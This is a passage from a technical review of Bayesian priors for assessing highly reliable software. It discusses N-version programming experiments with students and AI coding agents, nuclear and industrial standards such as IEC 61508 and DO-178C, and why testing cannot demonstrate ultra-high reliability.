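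If these programs had to pass 1,000 further tests drawn from the same inputs, practically none of those that fail on more than 10% of inputs would pass. Even if all 250 programs in the middle group passed, 96% of the programs that passed would be ones with no failure in van der Meulen's tests. For this population, passing all 1,000 tests is therefore strong evidence that a program has no fault those inputs can reveal.

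But these were first attempts, and certification comes after debugging. In a separate count, which includes Pascal programs, 41% of authors solved the same problem correctly on their first attempt and 83% by their last. The proportion of correct programs therefore depends heavily on the stage at which it is measured, and so does the choice of a point mass.

Other studies of the collection were also large. *An exploration of software faults and failure behaviour* (van der Meulen and colleagues, 2004) examined around 29,000 C programs written to one specification, and *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) examined 36,123. With samples this large, the main doubt is how closely contest programs resemble certified ones.

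### The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repeat

A smaller experiment comes closer to certification because every program first had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 students at two universities who each independently wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each accepted program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

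Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They asked for 69 programs, using different combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 passed the acceptance test.

| Failures in a million tests | Student versions, 1986 | AI versions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 27 |
| 1 to 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 to 99 | 6 | 2 |
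| 100 to 999 | 9 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 4 | 0 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 1 |

(Ron and colleagues say that 24 of the student versions failed at least once, but the original results list 21.)

The failure rates of the student versions spread over several orders of magnitude, much as a J-shaped distribution would. Fitting a Beta distribution by maximum likelihood gives b = 0.21, and the simple method gives 0.14. In the running example, those fits give forecasts of 0.64 and 0.73 for the next 10,000 trials. An assessor can also use the 27 observed failure rates directly as the prior, with equal weight on each, which gives a forecast of 0.55. All three forecasts lie between the 0.30 from the Jeffreys prior and the 0.79 from the J-shaped prior with b = 0.1.

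It makes almost no difference to the 0.55 whether the six versions without failures are perfect or fail once in a million trials.

For the AI versions, the best-fitting b is about 0.08, but the fit is poor. It predicts about 12 versions with 1 to 99 failures, and there were only 2. A point mass plus a cluster of imperfect programs around one failure in 2,400 trials describes the results better. Using the observed rates directly gives a forecast of about 0.7.

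The cluster comes from a mistake that many of the programs shared. One condition in the specification is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 210 pairs of failing versions, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, so the 48 versions are equivalent to far fewer than 48 independent draws from a distribution of failure probabilities. Where a few typical mistakes account for most failures, q will tend to take a few typical values, and no smooth prior will represent that well.

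These results also bear on whether worst-case priors are too severe, as critics complain. One such prior assumes that every imperfect product fails once in 3,400 trials, and the median failing student version failed about once in 3,800. If an assessor had known only that 27 of the 48 AI versions were failure-free, the worst-case forecast would have been 0.65, not far below the 0.7 obtained from the versions themselves. For the student versions, the worst-case forecast is 0.31, compared with 0.55 from the versions themselves.

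Knight and Leveson also asked the students how reliable their programs were. More than half of the 21 who answered said 0.95 or lower, yet even the worst version passed 99% of its tests. A prior that assumed imperfect programs were as unreliable as these students thought would treat 1,000 successes in a row as near proof of perfection, but most of the imperfect versions were more likely than not to pass 1,000 tests.

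### From these programs to certified products

Most of the contest programmers were between 18 and 25, and their "3n+1" programs averaged 37 lines. The student programs for the anti-missile system had between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson defended the use of students, pointing out that all were graduates or final-year students with high grades, and that the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. However, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that the use of students explains the higher rate in 1986.

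If certified products are better than these programs, it isn't clear whether the forecast should rise or fall. A larger share of perfect products would raise it, but imperfect products whose remaining faults rarely cause failures could lower it.

A program with no observed failure may still be imperfect. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3 in a million. One of the student versions failed twice in its million tests, so it would have had an 82% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure. The share of programs with no observed failure is therefore an upper limit on the share that is perfect with respect to the tests, and the gap between the two is unknown.

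The most reliable systems provide little failure data for fitting a prior. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't measure the reliability of life-critical software, whether or not it is built to tolerate faults. Measuring how reliability varies across many such systems would be harder still. If none of the earlier products has failed, the observed mean and variance are both zero, and the formula used for the ALCO engines gives no prior. Empirical Bayes therefore works best for products that fail fairly often, but the choice of prior matters least for those products.

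### Learning from earlier systems without a failure

An assessor who has only failure-free records can still ask what they imply about the development process. In their work on earlier similar systems, Zhao and colleagues treat each new program as a random draw from all the programs the process could produce for a given problem. The probability of perfection, θ, is then the share of draws that are perfect. If someone could tell which earlier products were perfect, estimating θ would be as simple as estimating a success probability from trials.

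Nobody can tell, because all an assessor sees is that a product has not failed yet. If L is the chance that an imperfect product passes its n trials, each failure-free record has probability

θ + (1-θ)L.

The closer L is to 1, the less an assessor can learn about θ from the record. Suppose ten earlier systems have all run without failure, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior on θ. The next system has a 0.92 chance of being perfect if imperfect systems would certainly have failed by now (L = 0), 0.83 if they had an even chance of surviving (L = 0.5), and 0.59 if they had a 90% chance of surviving (L = 0.9). The last figure is only slightly above the 0.5 the assessor started with.

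Long operating records therefore matter as much as the number of earlier systems. The assessor also needs some belief about L, and a uniform distribution for imperfect products would again make L look reassuringly small. Zhao and colleagues treat θ and the chance of drawing an imperfect product that passes as separate unknowns. They ask the assessor only for limited beliefs about these unknowns and look for conservative answers.

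They want these figures partly for two-channel protection systems like the one Popov modelled. Suppose channel A has a known failure probability, and channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect. If an independence condition holds, the system's failure probability is at most A's failure probability multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying A's failure probability by B's failure probability instead could give too low a figure, because both channels can be prone to fail on the same demands, as the Knight-Leveson results showed.

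An assessor who has only confidence bounds for the two figures can still multiply the bounds, but has to add the doubt about each. If the assessor has 95% confidence in each bound, the 5% doubts add to 10%, so the assessor can claim only 90% confidence in the result.

### Replacing a product with a better one

The closest comparable product is often the one being replaced. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old product's distribution as the prior for its replacement can be too optimistic once the replacement has passed some tests, even if the replacement is certainly no worse.

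For example, suppose the old product was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 trials. Its replacement is perfect if the old product was perfect, and otherwise fails once in 3,400 trials, so it is never worse. Before any tests, the old distribution gives the replacement a 0.50 chance of completing 10,000 trials without failure. This is slightly below the correct 0.53, so the assumption is cautious at this point.

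After 1,000 successes, the old distribution gives 0.99996, but the correct figure is 0.60, because the improvement has made the remaining faults rare enough to go undetected in the tests. To justify using the old prior, an assessor therefore needs to know not only that the product has improved but also how the improvement changed the spread of failure probabilities.

Slight doubt about the improvement can matter even more before testing. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system whose failure probability is known exactly, and an assessor who is c confident that the new one is no worse. If the assessor can say nothing more, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is

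1 - (1-q)c,

where q is the old system's failure probability. With q at 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 1 in 100, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt, as in the example from Bishop and colleagues.

An assessor with data on several earlier systems can use a two-stage model, which puts a prior on the parameters of the common distribution instead of fixing them at their fitted values. This avoids treating a fit to four diesel engines as exact. Littlewood and colleagues object that the model requires even more beliefs that people find hard to state, and that similar software used in different industries may differ in ways that matter. They think the case for similarity is stronger when one system replaces another in the same plant, with the same function and environment.

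### Rushby's proposal to test what standards achieve

Standards for critical software require developers to meet objectives, such as tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives at its strictest level and 26 at its fourth level. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that nobody can judge such a standard by counting the faults its final checks find, because reviewers expect to find none by then. They propose that meeting more objectives increases confidence that the software has no faults. That confidence would supply the point mass P on perfection, which the worst-case method would turn into a forecast.

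Flight tests before certification might include about 1,000 flights, whereas all the aircraft of one type may make hundreds of millions. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification initially needs to cover only the first few months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger. With P = 0.9, the worst-case chance that the next period is failure-free is 0.97, provided it includes no more flights than all those before it.

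They proposed two ways to check whether values of P like this are realistic. One was to ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of objectives, and to say how many might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should prevent. The other was to count how many such systems in service had never failed because of such a fault. They conceded that both approaches had weaknesses.

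The paper sets out a plan and reports no results. The plan also included showing certifiers the model with plausible numbers in it and asking whether it described what certification does. If the certifiers accepted the structure of the argument, the next task would be to find evidence for P itself.

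## What standards, regulators and assessors have accepted

Regulators have had to approve products without good evidence of how often similar products are perfect. Their rules for failure-free records mostly imply b = 1 or b = 1/2. The main nuclear, industrial and aviation rules use neither a J-shaped prior with b near 0.1 nor a point mass on perfection, and the standard for aircraft software doesn't assign software a failure probability.

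### Nuclear components that have never failed

The NRC maintains risk models of US commercial nuclear plants and uses them daily, for example to check a plant owner's analysis when the owner asks to change its licence. Idaho National Laboratory supplies these models with a Beta distribution for components that must work on demand and a gamma distribution for those that must keep running.

The models need a failure probability even for a component with no recorded failures. A common formula in nuclear risk assessment turns x failures in n demands into the estimate

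(x+1/2)/(n+1),

which is the posterior mean of q under the Jeffreys prior. A component with no failures in 1,000 demands therefore gets an estimate of about 1 in 2,000.

A plant risk model mainly needs the chance that a component will fail the next time it is needed in an accident, not the chance that it will work 10,000 times in a row. The use of the Jeffreys prior in these models is therefore weak support for the prior's forecast of 0.30 in the running example.

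### Imposing a known mean

The Jeffreys prior has a mean of 1/2, so when there are few demands it pulls the estimated probability of failure towards 1/2. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, gives an example from a standby system that injects coolant into boiling-water reactors. The customer wanted to know whether the system's reliability had changed between 1987 and 1993. Atwood considered six kinds of failure, such as being out of service for maintenance or failing to start, and gave each one a Jeffreys prior. Using the data from all seven years together, he estimated the system's probability of failing on demand at 0.058. When he analysed each year separately in the same way, the estimate for every year was higher than 0.058.

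The prior pulled each year's failure probabilities towards 1/2. In 1993 there were only two unplanned demands, and the system was available for both. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated probability that the system would be out for maintenance was still 0.17, although this happened only once in 63 demands over the seven years.

Atwood's solution is the constrained noninformative prior, which is as vague as possible for a mean m that the analyst chooses. The Jeffreys prior is flat on the scale φ = arcsin √q. To measure how flat another density g(φ) is, Atwood uses its entropy,

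-∫ g(φ) log g(φ) dφ,

and looks for the density with the highest entropy among those that give q an average of m. With one Lagrange multiplier for the total probability and another for the mean, setting the derivative to zero gives

log g(φ) = constant + tq.

Changing back to the q scale multiplies this density by the Jeffreys prior, so the result is proportional to

exp(tq) q^(-1/2) (1-q)^(-1/2).

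The analyst adjusts t until the mean equals m. If m is 1/2, t is zero and the result is the Jeffreys prior. If m is 0.001, t is -500.5, and the exponential removes most of the density at failure probabilities well above 0.001.

This isn't a Beta distribution, so Atwood tabulates the Beta distributions that have the same mean and variance. For m = 0.001, the approximation is Beta(498, 0.4985) on the p axis. Imposing a low mean failure probability therefore leaves b at about 1/2 and adds about 1/(2m) imaginary successes.

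| Prior | Chance of 10,000 more successes after 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys, no constraint | 0.30 |
| Constrained, mean failure probability 1 in 100 | 0.32 |
| Constrained, mean failure probability 1 in 1,000 | 0.36 |
| Constrained, mean failure probability 1 in 10,000 | 0.61 |

The mean makes little difference to the long forecast unless the imaginary successes are at least comparable in number with the real ones.

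In the coolant example, the constrained prior lowers the 1993 maintenance figure from 0.17 to about 0.02 and makes the yearly results comparable with the overall figure. However, Atwood took the means from the same seven years of data, so each year's record counts twice. Atwood says the prior should also reflect the uncertainty in an estimated mean, but doesn't make that adjustment.

With the Jeffreys prior, as with the uniform prior, listing more failure modes lowers the forecast. If the assessor gives each of six independent failure modes its own Jeffreys prior, the forecast in the running example drops from 0.30 to 0.0008.

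*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) surveys methods for when no failures have occurred. It classes both the Jeffreys prior and upper confidence limits as pessimistic. The alternatives are to use data from similar equipment, to use a constrained prior when only summary data exist, or to divide the system into parts that do have failure data. The Jeffreys prior is often pessimistic compared with a prior based on similar reliable equipment, but for a long service life it is more optimistic than the uniform prior.

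### The Los Alamos zero-failure test

An older procedure from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory asks engineers for their own prior. Waller and Martz (1977), in *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, assume a constant failure rate per hour. The engineer names a low rate and a high rate, with a 5% chance that the true rate is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. A gamma distribution with those two percentiles becomes the prior. If the requirement is a rate below r, the necessary test time without failure is

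θ/r - c,

where c is the number of failure-free hours that the prior is worth. The number θ depends on the required confidence and on the shape of the prior, which is the b of the Beta case.

In Waller and Martz's example, the requirement is 70% confidence that a component fails less than twice in a million hours. The engineer's limits are 0.085 and 4.8 failures per million hours, which give b = 1 and c = 603,440 hours. Waller and Martz round c to 600,000. The total needed is 601,987 hours, so the component must run for the remaining 1,987 hours without failure.

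The test adds almost nothing here because the prior already gives 69.9% confidence and the component has a 99.7% chance of passing. If c hadn't been rounded, the procedure would have required no testing, because the prior would have counted as more hours than the total needed. If 95% confidence is required, the test takes about 898,000 hours and the chance of passing falls to 40%.

The value of b depends only on the ratio between the engineer's two limits. Waller and Martz fitted priors to components listed in a 1975 reactor safety study, where the ratio was always 10, 100 or 1,000, giving b values of 2.45, 0.84 and 0.50 respectively. An engineer who is 90% sure of a failure rate to within a factor of 1,000 therefore gets a prior with roughly the shape of the Jeffreys prior near perfect reliability. For b to be 0.1, the limits would have to be about 13 orders of magnitude apart. Waller and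 Martz expected values between 0.25 and 10 to cover nearly every case in practice.

Choosing a gamma prior also affects the answer. In the running example, suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the failure probability lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. After 1,000 successes, a gamma prior with those limits gives a 0.48 chance of completing the service life. The 1975 study used log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. A log-normal prior with the same limits gives 0.67. Waller and Martz call their gamma priors slightly conservative by comparison, but a difference this large could decide whether a product is approved.

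### Demand counts in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Annex D of Part 7 lists the amount of failure-free operation that existing software needs to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures.

| Level | Failure probability on demand | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
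|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The table's figure of 460,000 hours for level 1 at 99% confidence must be a misprint, since even 95% confidence takes 3 million hours. The hours apply to systems that operate continuously or face frequent demands, for which level 4 means between one dangerous failure in a billion hours and one in 100 million.

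The counts come from the same classical calculation as the rule of three. With α equal to 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%, the number of demands is approximately

n = -ln(α)/q.

The numerator is 3.00 for 95% confidence and 4.61 for 99%. For level 2, the annex uses q = 0.001, which gives about 3,000 and 4,600 demands.

An assessor who follows the annex reaches practically the same decisions as one who uses a uniform prior (b = 1), although the calculation doesn't use a prior.

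The annex is stricter than the classical rule, because it uses the most demanding failure probability in each band. The 1,000 successes in the running example show with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.003, which falls within the level 2 band, but under the annex they are enough only for level 1. A product that fails once in 500 demands belongs in level 2, but it has only a 0.2% chance of passing 3,000 demands.

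Annex D of the standard is non-mandatory guidance. Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for checking level 4 systems, but Part 7 states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Objections to the counts for software

Daniels and Tudor think the counts give too much confidence in software, mainly because p need not be constant. They also object to adding up hours across many copies. In the model, a million copies running for an hour each count the same as one copy running for a million hours, but the short runs provide no evidence that the software can run for two hours, let alone a year.

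They also mention hidden features that only an unusual input will activate. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that opened after a particular series of keystrokes. An attacker could hide a harmful feature in the same way and choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to include. Littlewood's argument that failures look random because inputs arrive at random is weak here, since someone has arranged when the failure will happen.

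Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant p might be reasonable for a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Their objections therefore apply most strongly to the annex's figures for hours of continuous operation. The figures for demands are easier to defend if the system starts afresh on each demand, as the reactor protection system did.

### Testing again after a failure

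The annex covers only records without failures. Littlewood and Wright worked out what to require when testing resumes after a failure and engineers have fixed the fault. With a uniform prior, each failure adds 1 to b, so the posterior depends only on the total number of demands and the number of failures. The assessor can therefore prepare a table in advance.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that q is below 0.001 | Total demands for a 90% chance of 500 more successes |
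|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,450 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,298 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,147 |

The next test must make up the rest of the required total. If the first failure comes on demand 1,200, the bound on q requires another 5,435 demands without a failure. (Littlewood and Wright print 5,335, a subtraction error.) If the second test fails after 2,500 demands, the third must run for 8,402 - 3,700 = 4,702 demands without a failure.

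Under the bound on q, a late failure can make the next test shorter than the original. After a failure on the last of the 4,602 demands, the next test is only 2,033 demands long. Under the forecast of 500 more successes, the next test is always longer than the original, and even after a failure on the last demand it is 4,848 demands long. Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast rule, partly because they think a failure should always count against the system.

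In the reactor case, the testers prepared all the demands in advance and ran them in batches by type of emergency. They couldn't stop at the first failure, because the order was no longer random. The same table still applies if they complete every batch before counting the failures.

These rules assume that a repair leaves q unchanged. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing a fault because the fault may have contributed very little to q. They also ignore the possibility that the repair introduces a worse fault, and they admit that this makes their model less conservative than it should be.

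Atwood and Vaurio observe that even a few failures make the conclusions less sensitive to the prior. This is true of a bound on q. With no failures, reaching 99% confidence that q is below 0.001 requires 4,602 trials under the uniform prior, nearly three times the number required under the J-shaped prior with b = 0.1 (about 1,600). With one failure, the totals are 6,635 and about 4,800.

A failure in testing doesn't bring the two priors' long-term forecasts closer in relative terms. If one of the 1,000 tests in the running example had failed, the chance of completing 10,000 further trials without failure would be 0.008 under the uniform prior and 0.07 under the J-shaped one. These forecasts differ by a factor of about nine, as they do when every test succeeds.

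### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, its mean time to failure is

10 / -ln(1 - 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours.

With n copies on test, the average wait for the first failure is the average wait for one copy divided by n. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

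Butler and Finelli's requirement is ten times stricter than the civil aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours. At that target, 10,000 copies would take about 11 years on average to produce one failure, and a single failure isn't much evidence of the rate. For their own requirement, Butler and Finelli also design a test that can distinguish a satisfactory system from one that is ten times worse. The test runs until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 satisfactory copies.

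To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, the classical rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, as does IEC 61508 for level 4. With 10,000 copies running at once, that would take 34 years. The Jeffreys prior reduces the total to 1.9 billion hours, and the J-shaped prior with b = 0.1 reduces it to about 580 million, which would still take 10,000 copies more than six years. A prior with a point mass at a zero failure rate could make the test short enough to be practical, but nearly all of the confidence would then come from the prior.

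Butler and Finelli also consider predicting reliability from the rate at which debugging improves a program. They use data on six programs from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability fell roughly exponentially as programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

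Faster testing would help if a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for one failure is 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, but 16 days for one that receives one a month. They warn that such systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check the answers. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than actual use. Thousands of simulated demands were practical for the reactor protection system partly because reactor shutdowns are rare.

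Aviation authorities instead judge how developers produced and checked the software. DO-178C states that meeting one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". According to Daniels and Tudor, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. They cite nearly 30 years of experience and about 27,000 commercial jets in service in 2021.

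This record is good evidence that the development process catches coding errors. But it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and two Airbus A320 runway overruns in that group. Both kinds of failure matter to a passenger, so the record overstates the kind of success that p should measure.

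### What acceptance says about a prior

A regulator can accept a product without accepting the prior used in its statistical testing. In the reactor case, the licensing decision rested on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered the statistical test separately. The requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands was also modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system that used no software. The regulator's decision is therefore little evidence of what a uniform prior could justify for a product with no backup.

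Regulatory acceptance suggests that a rule is practical and that people with different interests can work with it. Atwood expects people with various agendas to challenge any risk assessment, and considers a noninformative prior ideal for defending one. But Atwood also warns that such a prior can be unrealistic, as the coolant example showed, so a prior that is easy to defend may still describe the products badly.

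Standards also disagree about numerical reliability claims for software. IEC 61508 allows failure-free operation to support them, whereas DO-178C rejects software failure rates for aircraft. Both standards cover systems that can kill people, so acceptance in one industry doesn't settle the question for another. In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues recommended a flat prior for testing automatic emergency brakes, but their proposal is not yet an accepted rule.

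Idaho National Laboratory has updated its nuclear component data with records through 2010, 2015 and 2020. If an estimate for a type of valve is too optimistic, later failures can reveal the error and the analysts can correct it. Most certification decisions lack this advantage. For a product that must never fail in service, an accident may be the first clear sign that the prior was too optimistic.
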